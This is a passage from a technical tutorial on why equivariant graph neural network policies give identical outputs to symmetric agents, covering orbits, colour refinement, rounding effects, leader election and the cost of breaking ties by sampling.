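Morris, who was also first author of the 2022 paper, avoids both faults in Proposition 1 of his paper with Cuenca Grau and Horrocks. They define a labelled graph to include its labels, so an automorphism has to preserve all of them. Their proof uses the whole automorphism, whatever it does to the other nodes, and is the one-line argument above in reverse.

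### What cannot break a tie

The proof relies only on the network being equivariant, so agents in the same orbit still get the same output after any change that keeps the network equivariant. Wider layers, more rounds of messages and further training all keep it equivariant. An equivariant central controller also gives these agents the same output, even though it sees all the observations at once.

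More powerful graph networks don't help either. Colour refinement has a family of stronger versions, called k-WL, which colour groups of $k$ nodes instead of single nodes, and researchers have built networks to match them. These networks can separate agents in different orbits that a plain message-passing network can't. But Lachi, Ferrini and colleagues (2025) point out in *Bridging Theory and Practice in Link Representation with Graph Neural Networks* that k-WL preserves automorphisms for every $k$, so it can't separate agents in the same orbit. They give its running time as $O(n^{k+1} \log n)$, which for a hundred agents and $k = 3$ means hundreds of millions of steps.

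Structural features such as neighbour or triangle counts, which designers often add to the observations, do not distinguish agents in the same orbit, because automorphisms preserve these features. A random number that a base station broadcasts to the whole team does not distinguish them either, because every agent receives the same number.

Nearly equal observations leave two agents nearly tied. Suppose a renumbering $\sigma$ preserves the links and carries $u$ to $v$, and rearranging the observations by $\sigma$ changes no agent's observation by more than $\varepsilon$. Suppose also that a change of this size in the observations moves no score by more than $L\varepsilon$, where $L$ measures how sensitive the network is. If $x$ is the list of observations, equivariance gives $f(x)_u = f(\sigma \cdot x)_v$, and therefore

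$$|f(x)_v - f(x)_u| = |f(x)_v - f(\sigma \cdot x)_v| \le L\varepsilon.$$

With $\varepsilon = 0.01$ and $L = 5$, the two agents' scores for any action differ by at most 0.05. If both agents act greedily, they can choose different actions only when each agent's two best scores are within 0.1 of each other.

### What falls outside the theorem

A designer can break a tie by changing the graph's labels or by changing the function. Unique identifiers and private random numbers change the labels. The network remains equivariant, but the labelled graph no longer has an automorphism that maps one agent to the other, so the two agents are in different orbits. The theorem still applies to the new graph, but it no longer requires these agents to get the same output.

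A network that reads messages in a fixed order, as BiCNet does, is not equivariant, so the step of the proof that uses equivariance fails. Morris, Barrett and Pretorius also place RIAL, DIAL and SchedNet, three other methods for learned communication, outside their framework because they use a fixed message-passing structure. Giving each agent its own weights has a similar effect, since swapping two agents then also swaps their networks.

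Floating-point rounding can also make a network slightly order-dependent. In standard double precision, adding 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3 from left to right gives 0.6000000000000001, and adding them in the opposite order gives 0.6. Two agents that should get the same output can therefore get outputs that differ in the last digits if they have three or more neighbours and add up the messages in different orders. A team that splits up for this reason in simulation may not split up on other hardware.

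### Sampled actions

When agents sample their actions, the theorem guarantees that those in the same orbit have the same probability distribution, but they can still draw different actions. Symmetry rules out a preference about who does what, so the outcome "drone 1 east, drone 2 west" has exactly the same probability as the reverse.

A single random draw of actions can be enough to permanently break the tie between agents in the same orbit. Morris, Barrett and Pretorius explain how this happens in their simulated drone search, where the agents have recurrent networks and observe their own last action. All the drones start with the same distribution over actions. If it spreads its probability over several actions, some drones will probably draw different ones. At the next step they observe different last actions, so their labels differ, and their recurrent networks keep the difference in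 memory. From then on the policy can send them to different parts of the field.

All three ingredients are necessary. A policy that puts nearly all its probability on one action rarely produces different draws. Drones that neither observe nor remember what they did remain tied until their surroundings differ. With greedy actions the process never starts, and according to the paper, researchers commonly switch to greedy actions when they evaluate a trained team. So a team can learn to split up during training and then fail to do so in the test.

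### Choosing a partner

Sometimes an agent has to choose another agent, for example to hand over a task or to open a radio channel. The network then needs a score for each pair. The theorem extends to pairs: if one automorphism carries $u$ to $h$ and $v$ to $k$, an equivariant network gives the pair $(u,v)$ the same score as $(h,k)$. Kim, Lee and Oh (2025), in *Symmetry-Aware GFlowNets*, prove this by treating the scores as a table with a row and a column for every agent. Renumbering the agents moves the rows and columns together, so

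$$f(G)_{uv} = f(\sigma \cdot G)_{\sigma(u)\sigma(v)} = f(G)_{hk}.$$

In a star whose four leaves have the same observation, the leaves are interchangeable, so the hub must score all four equally. The weights that TarMAC puts on the leaves' incoming messages must also be equal, so the hub cannot learn to favor one leaf's message.

If the hub samples a partner and the leaves are its only candidates, each leaf has probability one quarter. If it takes the highest score, the program needs a rule for breaking ties, and most code takes the first entry in the list. That rule depends on the numbering, so it is not equivariant, but it works for the hub because only one agent is choosing. In a ring of four with identical observations, every agent scores its two neighbours equally. If each agent chooses its lowest-numbered neighbour, agents 1 and 2 choose each other, agent 3 chooses 2 and agent 4 chooses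 1. Agents 3 and 4 are left without a partner, although they could have paired up.

When the hub samples, it will often pick one of several interchangeable candidates even if a different candidate has the highest probability. Suppose a fifth leaf sees a target, and the network makes it twice as likely to be picked as any one of the four identical leaves. The hub still picks it only one time in three, because the four identical leaves together have twice its probability.

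Kim and colleagues found this effect in GFlowNets, networks that build objects such as molecules step by step and aim to produce each one with a probability proportional to its reward. Attaching a new atom to either of two atoms in the same orbit gives the same molecule, so the chance of reaching it is twice the chance of either step. They show that if training ignores this, a network that builds graphs node by node favours less symmetric ones. The problem is common because more than half the molecules in the ZINC250k dataset have some symmetry besides the identity.

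Many networks compute one output per agent and then combine two of these outputs into a score for the pair. This creates more ties than equivariance requires. In a ring of six identical agents, agent 1 is next to agent 2 and opposite agent 4. No automorphism maps the pair $(1,2)$ to the pair $(1,4)$, because automorphisms preserve distance. But all six agents have the same output, so any score computed from two outputs is the same for both pairs. Lachi and colleagues prove that this limit holds no matter how powerful the network that computes the outputs is.

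Kim and colleagues get around it in their synthetic experiments by adding the length of the shortest path between the two nodes, which is 1 for neighbours in the ring and 3 for opposite agents. *Labeling Trick* (2020) gives a general method, which marks the two agents with a special label and then runs the network on the marked graph. A sufficiently expressive network can then give two pairs the same value exactly when they are in the same orbit of pairs, which adds the converse to the theorem for pairs. This takes a separate run for each pair, or 15 runs for the ring of six.

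### What ties cost in link prediction

Link prediction, the task of guessing which pairs of nodes should be linked, relies on the same kind of score. Shao, Käfer and colleagues (2026), in *Edge-Level Automorphism in GNNs*, measure how many links a standard network cannot tell apart. They sort the nodes by colour refinement and call a link indistinguishable if another link has the same two colours at its ends. The edge automorphism ratio is the share of such links, raised to a power of at most one to spread out small values.

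In the ring of four where agents 1 and 2 see a target, links 2–3 and 4–1 each join an agent that sees it to one that does not. Link 1–2 joins two agents that see the target, and link 3–4 joins two that do not. Links 2–3 and 4–1, half of the total, are therefore indistinguishable from each other, and without the extra power the ratio is 0.5.

The ratio can overstate what symmetry forces. Shao and colleagues give the example of a triangular prism, which is two triangles with matching corners linked. Every node has three neighbours and the same colour, so all nine links count as indistinguishable and the ratio is 1. But no automorphism maps a side of a triangle to one of the three links that join the triangles. A network with a better pair score could distinguish the two kinds of link.

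For their main test, they built larger graphs from two copies of a citation network and varied the ratio. They used mean reciprocal rank to measure how highly a network ranks true links among false candidates. A true link scores 100 in first place, 50 in second, 33 in third, and so on. On graphs made from the Cora network, a standard graph convolutional network fell from 42.3 at a ratio of 0.19 to 12.8 at 0.90. On those made from Citeseer, it fell from 49.8 at 0.10 to 10.6 at 0.94. The chance that a true link outscores a random false one fell much less, from 99.7 to 91.8 per cent on Citeseer.

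Symmetry may not explain the whole fall. The Cora graphs grow from 10,556 to 17,549 links over the same range, and the construction places the added links at random, so no network could predict them. The published tables also contain errors. One entry gives a mean reciprocal rank of 170.99 when the maximum is 100, and the results for two of the models are nearly identical on Cora and Citeseer. The figures for the standard network show neither problem, so they are better evidence than the comparisons between models.

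The pattern is weaker on real graphs. Shao and colleagues also tested their own network, which breaks ties by adding noise and randomly dropping links. On the four real graphs where they used the mean reciprocal rank, it beat the best competitor by 1.3 points at a ratio of 0.14, 19.5 at 0.22, 1.0 at 0.31 and 8.9 at 0.33. Lachi and colleagues, who used a different measure of symmetry, found that simple models were good enough on graphs with little symmetry and that more expressive ones did significantly better as symmetry increased.

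## What a given network can tell apart, and how to test it

Equivariance forces identical outputs only for agents in the same orbit, but a message-passing network may also give identical outputs to agents in different orbits. This can happen because the network has too few rounds of message passing, because it summarises messages too crudely, or because no number of rounds can separate the agents. A procedure called colour refinement predicts these additional matches without running the network.

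### Colour refinement on a line of seven agents

Every agent starts with a colour that stands for its observation, so agents with equal observations have equal colours. In each round, every agent gets a new colour made from its own old colour and the multiset of its neighbours' old colours. Kiefer and de Mel (2025), in *A Classification of Long-Refinement Graphs for Colour Refinement*, write the rule as

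$$\chi^i(v) = \big(\chi^{i-1}(v),\; \{\!\!\{\chi^{i-1}(u) : u \in N(v)\}\!\!\}\big),$$

where $\chi^i(v)$ is the colour of agent $v$ after $i$ rounds. Two agents with the same colour separate when some colour is more common among one agent's neighbours than among the other's. Once separated, they stay separated. The procedure stops at the first round that splits nothing, and the agents that still share a colour form a colour class. In Python:

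```
def colours(neighbours, observation, rounds):
    colour = dict(observation)
    for _ in range(rounds):
        pair = {v: (colour[v],
                    tuple(sorted(colour[u] for u in neighbours[v])))
                for v in neighbours}
        name = {p: i for i, p in enumerate(sorted(set(pair.values())))}
        colour = {v: name[pair[v]] for v in neighbours}
    return colour
```

The dictionary `observation` gives each agent a whole number, with equal numbers for equal observations.

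Suppose seven agents with identical observations stand in a line, numbered 1 to 7.

- After one round the classes are {1,7} and {2,3,4,5,6}, because the end agents have one neighbour and the others have two.
- After two rounds they are {1,7}, {2,6} and {3,4,5}, because only agents 2 and 6 have both an end agent and an inner agent as neighbours.
- After three rounds they are {1,7}, {2,6}, {3,5} and {4}, because agents 3 and 5 each have a neighbour in {2,6} and agent 4 does not.

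A fourth round splits no classes. The only symmetry of the line besides the identity is the flip, so these four classes are also its orbits. Classes and orbits are always the same on trees, which include lines, stars and chains of command. On other graphs a class can contain several orbits, but refinement never splits an orbit, because automorphisms preserve both observations and neighbours.

### Why a network cannot separate more

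*How Powerful are Graph Neural Networks?* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2018) and *Weisfeiler and Leman Go Neural* (Morris, Ritzert and colleagues, 2018) both prove that a message-passing network cannot distinguish more than colour refinement does.

The proof is by induction on the number of rounds. Suppose that after $t$ rounds, agents with the same colour have the same state. If two agents share a colour after round $t+1$, they also shared one after round $t$, and their neighbours had the same multiset of colours. The two agents therefore have equal states and receive equal multisets of messages, so the update function gives them equal new states, whatever the weights. Adding a summary of the whole team does not distinguish them, because every agent receives the same summary.

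Morris, Ritzert and colleagues also prove the converse, that for any labelled graph, some choice of weights makes a simple sum-based network match refinement round for round. Xu, Hu and colleagues show that matching refinement requires the network to give different multisets of messages different summaries. A sum can meet this requirement if the network first encodes the states suitably. An average keeps only the proportions of the different messages, and a maximum loses how often each one occurs.

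The choice matters a great deal on the line of seven. Let every agent start with state 1, and let its new state be its own state plus the sum of its neighbours' states:

| Agent | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| After round 1 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| After round 2 | 5 | 8 | 9 | 9 | 9 | 8 | 5 |
| After round 3 | 13 | 22 | 26 | 27 | 26 | 22 | 13 |

The states separate exactly as the colours do. If each agent instead adds the average of its neighbours' states, all seven agents have state 2 after one round, 4 after two and 8 after three. No choice of weights can separate them, because the average of identical states is that same state. Attention weights that add up to one, as in TarMAC, have the same limitation. A designer who uses averages can put each agent's number of neighbours into its observation.

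### Too few rounds

A network with $K$ rounds cannot separate agents that still share a colour after $K$ rounds of refinement. With two rounds, agents 3, 4 and 5 in the line always get the same output, although agent 4 is alone in its orbit. Separating agent 3 from agent 4 takes three rounds, one for agent 1's state to reflect that it has only one neighbour and two more for that information to reach agent 3.

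Longer lines need more rounds of refinement. In a line of 101 agents, it takes 50 rounds to separate the middle agent from the two beside it. Morris, Barrett and Pretorius fixed the number of rounds at four in their experiments with teams. On a line of eleven agents, four rounds leave agents 5, 6 and 7 in one class, although agent 6 is alone in its orbit.

Refinement takes at most $n-1$ rounds on a graph with $n$ nodes. Kiefer and de Mel study the graphs that need all $n-1$ rounds, the smallest of which has ten nodes. On random graphs, two rounds almost always suffice. *The Iteration Number of Colour Refinement* (2020) identifies the number of rounds with the depth a network needs to output the final classes.

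Adding layers can increase a network's expressive power until it has as many rounds as refinement needs. The claim in *Graph Neural Networks Applications Across Domains* that adding layers adds no expressive power is true only after that point. More rounds also use more bandwidth, and in very deep networks the nodes' states tend to become alike.

Designers can save one round by including each agent's number of neighbours in its observation, so two rounds are enough for the line of seven. Agents with memory can also spread rounds over several time steps by continuing from their previous states. Two steps of four rounds can separate as much as eight rounds, as long as the links and observations stay the same.

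### The Frucht graph

A network can't tell some agents apart, however many rounds it has. The Frucht graph, which Robert Frucht described in 1949, has twelve nodes with three neighbours each, and its only automorphism is the identity. It is a ring of twelve agents, numbered 1 to 12 in order, with the added links 1–8, 2–12, 3–11, 4–6, 5–10 and 7–9.

If all the agents have the same observation, each has three neighbours of the same colour, so the first round of refinement does not separate any of them. All twelve agents therefore share one colour class, although each is in its own orbit. With five actions per agent, equivariance allows all $5^{12} = 244{,}140{,}625$ joint actions, but a message-passing network that picks actions greedily can choose only the five in which every agent takes the same action.

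Message passing misses some differences between the agents. Agents 3, 10 and 11 are in no triangle, and each of the others is in exactly one. If we add this fact to the observations, refinement starts with two classes and has 4, 7, 10 and then 12 after successive rounds, so four rounds separate all twelve agents. This separation also proves that the graph has no symmetry, since automorphisms preserve triangles.

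In molecules, colour classes are often coarser than orbits. Xu, Tao and Tan (2026), in *Automorphism-Induced Non-Canonicity in Top-k Explanations of Graph Neural Networks*, compared the two on 188 molecules from MUTAG, a standard dataset, and found coarser classes in 45.2 per cent of them. The coarser classes tied 731 pairs of atoms that an automorphism relates and 325 pairs that none does. They matched refinement to a three-layer network, so some of the 325 extra ties may come from its small depth.

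Graphs whose colour classes equal their orbits are called refinable. According to *A Hierarchy of Tinhofer Graphs* (Bhattacharjee, Panse and Sarma, 2026), no known algorithm recognises them in polynomial time. For a team of ordinary size, a designer can still compute both partitions and compare them. If refinement gives every agent its own colour, each agent must also be alone in its orbit, so there is no need to compute the orbits.

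### What more expressive networks add

Higher-order networks, which match the k-WL procedures of the previous section, can detect triangles and larger patterns. Their memory grows as $n^k$, according to *Quantum Graph Neural Networks* (2026), a survey that also covers classical networks. For a hundred agents and $k=3$, that is a million states. Morris, Cuenca Grau and Horrocks prove that for every $k \geq 3$ there are graphs on which refinement with groups of $k$ nodes finds the orbits and refinement with groups of $k-1$ does not, so no fixed $k$ works for all graphs.

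Subgraph networks need less computation. For a team of $n$ agents, they run an ordinary network on $n$ copies of the graph, each with a different node marked. The mark allows an agent to detect its own triangles, because its neighbours can count how many of their other neighbours are also next to the marked agent.

In *Message Passing on the Edge*, Barceló, Jogl and colleagues (2025) introduce EB-GNN, a network that keeps its states on the links. It updates each link's state using the other links at its two ends and the triangles that contain it. EB-GNN needs memory proportional to the number of links and close to linear time on most real graphs, whereas networks modelled on refinement of pairs need quadratic memory and cubic time. They prove that EB-GNN distinguishes everything a network with triangle counts can, so it can separate all twelve agents of the Frucht graph. It cannot separate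 a square of four agents from a pentagon of five beside it, because every agent there has two neighbours and there are no triangles.

For a team, where the states are stored matters as much as the computing resources they need. Two agents that exchange messages can jointly maintain the state of their link, but a state for two agents without a link needs a central computer or a relay.

None of these networks can separate agents in the same orbit, so if a graph's colour classes already equal its orbits, a more expressive network cannot separate any more of its agents. Morris, Barrett and Pretorius designed a box-pushing task in which robots must instead distinguish two whole layouts that colour refinement cannot tell apart.

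### Nearly symmetric teams

Colour refinement treats battery levels of 0.50 and 0.52 as different, so one small difference can make it distinguish every agent in a team. By the bound in the previous section, however, the agents' scores may hardly change. If a renumbering preserves the links, carries agent $u$ to agent $v$ and changes no agent's observation by more than $\varepsilon$, the two agents' scores for any action differ by at most $L\varepsilon$. The constant $L$ measures the network's sensitivity and depends on its weights. In the network in the table above, each round adds a state to at most two others, so an error can at most triple per round and $L$ is at most 27 after three rounds. With averages instead of sums, the growth does not depend on the number of neighbours. *Approximately Equivariant Graph Networks* (2023) cites a general result that such an $L$ exists for networks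 that use normalised sums and whose message and update functions have bounds of this kind.

Let $\delta = L\varepsilon$, and let $a$ be the action agent $u$ scores highest. If $a$ leads every other action $b$ by more than $2\delta$, then

$$s_v(a) \ge s_u(a) - \delta > s_u(b) + \delta \ge s_v(b),$$

so agent $v$ also chooses $a$. Here $s_u(a)$ is agent $u$'s score for action $a$.

For example, two drones have battery levels of 0.50 and 0.52 and send these levels to each other. Each scores east as three times its own level plus the other's, and west as its own level plus twice the other's. The first drone scores east 2.02 and west 1.54, and the second scores them 2.06 and 1.52, so both fly east. Here $L$ is 4 and $\delta$ is 0.08, so a lead of more than 0.16 guarantees that both drones make the same choice. Both leads are about 0.5.

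Other weights can separate the drones. If the score for east is the drone's own battery level minus the other's, and the score for west is always 0, the scores for east are −0.02 and 0.02. With greedy actions, the drone with the fuller battery flies east and the other flies west. This works only if both drones use the same two readings. If a message arrives late or noisy, each drone may calculate that its own battery is fuller.

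Sampling needs a much larger difference in scores. If the probabilities are proportional to the exponentials of the scores, these drones fly in different directions 50 per cent of the time, as they would if they tossed coins. Multiplying the scores for east by 250 raises this to 99 per cent.

### A test procedure

The following test compares a real network with these predictions.

1. List everything the network reads about each agent, including its memory, and give two agents the same starting colour only if all of it matches.
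2. Compute the orbits with nauty, and the colour classes after as many rounds as the network has.
3. Run the network on inputs with known ties, such as a ring with identical observations, the line of seven, the Frucht graph and the first step of a recorded episode. Switch off sampling and any other randomness. Compare the scores, since agents with different scores often choose the same action.
4. Renumber the agents several times, move the outputs back to their agents and compare them with the original outputs.
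5. Repeat the test with random weights.

The starting colours are easy to get wrong. Xu, Tao and Tan found that colouring atoms by only the largest entry in their feature list created false symmetries in one dataset. Their graph convolutional network also scaled each message by the number of neighbours of both the sender and the receiver. When they left these counts out of the starting colours, only 42.5 per cent of the pairs that refinement predicted would be tied were tied.

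| Agents compared | Outputs | Likely causes |
|---|---|---|
| Same orbit | Different | Order-dependent code, an input missing from step 1, or rounding |
| Same class, different orbits | Different | A network stronger than message passing, or an input missing from step 1 |
| Different classes | Same | Averages or maxima, or weights that ignore the difference |

Step 4 helps with the first row because renumbering the agents changes the outputs if the program adds an identifier based on an agent's place in the list, but not if the identifier is part of the observation and moves with the agent. In that case, the orbits from step 2 should already reflect the identifier.

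Step 5 helps with the last row. If random weights separate two agents and the trained weights do not, the architecture is not the cause. Training can make a large difference. Xu, Tao and Tan trained a network that takes chemical bond types as input and tested it on pairs of atoms that only bond types distinguish. It separated 99.7 per cent of these pairs in MUTAG but only 13.9 per cent in Mutagenicity, a larger dataset where bond types vary less. A network without bond types as input separated none in either dataset.

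### Ties broken by rounding

Rounding can cause a false positive in this test. In the previous section's example, two tied agents add the messages 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3 in opposite orders and get slightly different totals. If an agent flies east when its total exceeds 0.6 and west otherwise, one agent flies east and the other west, so the team appears to have broken a tie that no equivariant network can break.

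This cannot happen if all the messages are equal, because their order then makes no difference. Park, Park and Hwang (2026) prove in *On the Expressive Power of Floating-Point Transformers* that, when all its inputs differ, a transformer without position labels can use rounding errors to recover the order of every input from the third onwards.

The errors are usually tiny. In *Impacts of floating-point non-associativity on reproducibility for HPC and deep learning applications*, Shanmugavelu, Taillefumier and colleagues (2024) shuffled lists of random 64-bit numbers and summed them again. The totals changed by about $2 \times 10^{-15}$ for a hundred numbers and by up to $4 \times 10^{-13}$ for a million. Graphics processors compute some sums in an order that varies between runs, so outputs can differ even when the numbering stays the same.

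Tiny errors can still change decisions when two scores are almost equal. In *Evaluating invariance training with certified answer-changing controls in neural graph algorithms* (2026), a message-passing network changed labels that should have stayed the same in 0.01 per cent of test pairs with 16 nodes and 1.48 per cent with 64. No such changes occurred when the 16-node test was rerun in 32-bit arithmetic. Symmetric tasks are especially prone to this problem because they can have equally good options with almost the same score, such as flying a drone east or west.

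Running the network in 64-bit instead of 32-bit arithmetic tests whether rounding caused a difference. A rounding error should shrink by a factor of several hundred million, while a difference with another cause stays about the same size. Sorting the messages by value before adding them makes the total independent of the numbering, so both agents in the example above fly east. *Logical Characterizations of Recurrent Graph Neural Networks with Reals and Floats* (2024) includes this sorting in its definition of a network.

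## When the task needs different actions, and what a tie costs

A tie does no harm if the task never needs the tied agents to act differently, and a designer can check this before training. The designer finds the orbits of the team's labelled graph at some moment, then looks for an optimal joint action (one action for each agent) that gives the same action to all agents in each orbit. If none exists, no equivariant policy with greedy actions can be optimal.

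This follows from the theorem on orbits. An optimal policy picks an optimal joint action, and an equivariant greedy policy picks a joint action that is constant on every orbit. Conversely, if some optimal joint action is constant on every orbit, some equivariant policy produces it. For a message-passing network, the test must use colour classes instead of orbits. An optimal joint action is one that earns the most reward over the rest of the episode, averaged over all the situations that fit what the agents observe.

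### Four tasks

In many tasks there is no need to list the optimal joint actions, because a property of the orbits settles the question.

- If the agents must all agree on a value, every optimal joint action is constant on the whole team, so the test never rules the task out.
- If they must split up completely, each taking a different part of a field to search, every orbit must have only one member.
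- If they must colour the graph, so that no two linked agents have the same colour, no link may join two agents of one orbit. With one colour available per orbit this is also sufficient.
- If they must elect exactly one leader, at least one orbit must have a single member.

Applied to some of the graphs from earlier sections, with identical observations unless the table says otherwise, the test gives:

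| Graph | Agree | Colour | Elect a leader | Split up completely |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Star with four leaves | Yes | Yes | Yes, the hub | No |
| Line of seven | Yes | Yes | Yes, agent 4 | No |
| Line of four | Yes | No | No | No |
| Ring of six | Yes | No | No | No |
| Ring of six, agent 1 sees a target | Yes | Yes | Yes, agent 1 or 4 | No |
| Ring of six, agents 1, 2 and 4 see it | Yes | Yes | Yes, any agent | Yes |

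An equivariant network cannot colour the line of four correctly, because its two middle agents are linked and share an orbit, so they get the same colour. The line of seven passes with two colours, since alternating them gives the same colour to agents that share an orbit (1 and 7, 2 and 6, 3 and 5). The plain ring of six can also be coloured correctly with two colours, but its six agents form one orbit, so an equivariant network gives every linked pair the same colour.

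In the Frucht graph, every agent is alone in its orbit, so some equivariant function can elect a leader. A greedy message-passing network cannot elect one, because all twelve agents share one colour class.

Morris and colleagues measured the effect of failing the test in their drone search, where four drones look for a hidden target in a uniform field and see only the ground beneath them. The search took longer with greedy actions than with sampled ones for all five communication methods that they evaluated both ways. The gap ranged from 0.2 to 2.3 steps and was largest for CommNet, which needed 11.5 steps with sampling and 13.8 without. Drones that moved purely at random needed 17.4. They also report that sampling consistently left the drones further apart, but in their own figures TarMAC's drones were closer together with sampling (7.4) than without (8.7).

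### Why identical agents cannot elect a leader

Dana Angluin proved in *Local and Global Properties in Networks of Processors* (1980) that identical deterministic machines in a ring can never elect a leader. The result applies to any program, not just neural networks, as long as all the machines run the same one from the same starting state, without identifiers or random numbers. It holds even if they have any amount of memory, exchange messages for any number of rounds and know how many of them there are.

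The lecture notes *Leader Election* give a proof by induction on the rounds. At the start, every agent is in the same state $s_0$. Suppose that after round $k$ every agent is in the same state $s_k$. Then in round $k+1$:

1. Each agent computes its messages from $s_k$. It may send one message $c$ clockwise and a different message $d$ anticlockwise, but every agent sends the same pair.
2. Each agent therefore receives $c$ from its anticlockwise neighbour and $d$ from its clockwise neighbour.
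3. Each agent computes its new state from $s_k$, $c$ and $d$. The inputs and the program are the same for everyone, so all agents reach the same state $s_{k+1}$.

Whether an agent declares itself leader depends only on its state. If one agent declares itself leader after some round, all of them do so after that round, so a ring of $n$ agents has either no leader or $n$ leaders.

Attempts to get around the proof fail in one of these two ways. For example, suppose each agent computes a number and becomes leader if its number is larger than both neighbours'. All the numbers are equal, so nobody becomes leader. If the rule is "at least as large", everybody does. Letting agents tell clockwise from anticlockwise does not help either, since the proof already allows it.

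The proof assumes that the agents work in step, but the result also holds when messages arrive after unpredictable delays. An algorithm that works for every pattern of delays must also work when all messages take equally long, and in that case the agents work in step.

According to *Symmetry Breaking in Anonymous Networks*, Angluin used an unusual model of computation, but her proof works for all reasonable models of parallel computation. The proof uses coverings. One graph covers a smaller one if we can match each of its nodes to a node of the smaller graph so that their neighbours match one to one. For example, a ring of six agents covers a ring of three if we match agents 1 and 4 to one node, 2 and 5 to the next, and 3 and 6 to the last. Agents matched to the same node can stay in the same state for ever, and then none of them can be the only leader. They also have the same colour in every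 round of colour refinement, whether or not an automorphism relates them.

*Leader Election* extends the impossibility to complete graphs and to complete bipartite graphs, in which the agents form two groups and each agent is linked to every agent in the other group. The bipartite result doesn't hold when one group has a single member, because the graph is then a star and its hub can lead.

### Where identical behaviour helps

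Some tasks reward the team only if everyone does the same thing. In the box-pushing task of Morris and colleagues, a small box moves only if the four robots attached to it all push in the same direction, and a large box needs eight. Tied agents that act greedily always choose the same action, without exchanging messages.

Sampling makes agreement less likely. If $N$ agents draw independently from one distribution that gives target $k$ probability $p_k$, they all choose the same target with probability $\sum_k p_k^N$. This equals 1 only if a single target has all the probability. Two agents that choose uniformly among eight targets agree one time in eight, and four agents agree one time in 512. Even if the policy puts 90 per cent of its probability on one target, four agents all choose that target only 66 per cent of the time.

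Making agents more random to separate them therefore makes them worse at acting together when a task requires it. Yuan, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Theory of Scene*, call this two-sided problem the symmetry trap and built a benchmark for language-model agents in which some targets need one agent and others need the whole team.

### What independent sampling achieves

Suppose $N$ tied agents must choose $N$ different targets out of $K$. They draw independently from the same probabilities $p_1, \dots, p_K$. For any particular set of $N$ targets, the agents can share them out in $N!$ ways, and each way has a probability equal to the product of the targets' probabilities. Adding up over all sets of $N$ targets gives

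$$P = N! \sum_{k_1 < \dots < k_N} p_{k_1} p_{k_2} \cdots p_{k_N}.$$

To find the best distribution, change only $p_1$ and $p_2$ and keep their total fixed. Each term of the sum contains neither of them, one of them or both, so the sum has the form

$$A + B(p_1 + p_2) + C\,p_1 p_2,$$

where $A$, $B$ and $C$ depend only on the other targets and are never negative. The total $p_1 + p_2$ does not change, so only the product matters, and it is largest when $p_1 = p_2$. The same holds for any other pair. Evening out two unequal probabilities therefore never lowers $P$, and the best the agents can do is to give every target probability $1/K$. Yuan and colleagues reach the same conclusion with a classical result, Maclaurin's inequality.

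With equal probabilities, we can count the agents one at a time. The first may choose any target, the second avoids it with probability $1 - 1/K$, the third avoids both earlier choices with probability $1 - 2/K$, and so on. Hence

$$P \le \Big(1 - \frac{1}{K}\Big)\Big(1 - \frac{2}{K}\Big)\cdots\Big(1 - \frac{N-1}{K}\Big).$$

The birthday problem uses the same calculation to find the probability that no two people in a room share a birthday. The bound depends only on $N$ and $K$, so training or tuning the shared policy cannot improve on it.

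| Agents | Targets | Highest chance that all differ | Different targets chosen, on average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| 3 | 3 | 0.22 | 2.1 |
| 4 | 4 | 0.094 | 2.7 |
| 10 | 10 | 0.0004 | 6.5 |
| 2 | 8 | 0.875 | 1.9 |
| 4 | 8 | 0.41 | 3.3 |

The last column is $K\big(1 - (1 - 1/K)^N\big)$, because each target goes unchosen with probability $(1-1/K)^N$. How much reward a tie loses depends heavily on the task's reward rule. If ten agents earn something for each of ten targets that at least one of them covers, sampling gets them about 65 per cent of the maximum on average. If they earn a reward only when all ten targets are covered, they succeed about once in 2,800 attempts.

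Spare targets make collisions less likely, but a team needs many of them because the number of pairs that could collide grows with the square of the team's size. Ten agents need about 430 targets to all choose different ones 90 per cent of the time.

### What repeated attempts add

If a failed attempt only wastes time, the agents can try again. With a chance $q$ of success each time, they succeed at least once in $T$ independent attempts with probability $1 - (1-q)^T$, and they need $1/q$ attempts on average. Two drones that each toss a fair coin to choose east or west will choose different directions at least once in five attempts with probability 97 per cent. Four agents that each pick one of four targets at random need 10.7 attempts on average to cover all four, and 24 attempts for a 90 per cent chance of doing so.

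The agents finish much sooner if each one that is alone at its target stays there and the others choose again among the free targets. This takes two rounds on average with two agents, 2.6 with three, and 3.1 with four, less than a third of the 10.7 above. The agents must be able to observe whether they collided and which targets are free. Once one agent has a target and another does not, their observations differ and they are no longer tied.

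Yuan and colleagues use a task of this kind. Two agents face eight targets, each agent chooses one target per step, and both take their targets unless they chose the same one. A perfect team finishes in four steps. Two tied agents that sample finish in four steps with probability at most

$$\frac78 \times \frac56 \times \frac34 \times \frac12 \approx 0.27.$$

This figure makes sampling look worse than it is, because the benchmark allows ten steps. If the agents always choose evenly among the remaining targets, they finish within ten steps 98 per cent of the time. On average they need $8/7 + 6/5 + 4/3 + 2 \approx 5.7$ steps, while one agent working alone would need eight. The tie therefore adds 1.7 steps to the four that perfectly coordinated agents would need. More than half of that delay comes at the end, when two targets remain and the agents collide half the time.

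Retrying doesn't help tied agents that act greedily, because they make the same choice every time. It also doesn't help if the first failure ends the episode, as when two cars enter a junction together.

### A shared policy that earns almost nothing

Kuba, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Trust Region Policy Optimisation in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, give an example in which the loss grows exponentially with the size of the team. An even number $n$ of agents each choose 0 or 1, once. The team earns 1 if the first half of the agents all choose 0 and the second half all choose 1, or the other way round. It earns nothing otherwise. Agents with separate policies can earn 1 every time. If they all choose 0 with the same probability $\theta$, each of the two winning outcomes has probability $\theta^{n/2}(1-\theta)^{n/2}$. This is largest at $\theta = 1/2$, so the best expected reward is

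$$2 \cdot \frac{1}{2^{n/2}} \cdot \frac{1}{2^{n/2}} = \frac{2}{2^n}.$$

The calculation is correct. It gives 1/2 for two agents, the same as for the two drones. It gives 1/8 for four agents and 1/512 for ten.

Most of this loss arises because the reward requires one fixed half of the team to choose 0 and the other half to choose 1, and the agents do not know which half they are in. With four agents, the outcome 0, 0, 1, 1 earns the reward and 0, 1, 0, 1 does not, although both split the team evenly. If any even split counted, the same coin tosses would earn 0.375 with four agents and 0.25 with ten. The designer could also add one bit to each agent's observation to indicate its half, and a single shared network could then assign the correct action to each half and earn the full reward.

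The example therefore shows the loss that results when one policy acts on identical inputs. Kuba and colleagues present this loss as a drawback of shared weights, but shared weights don't cause it when the inputs differ in the right way.

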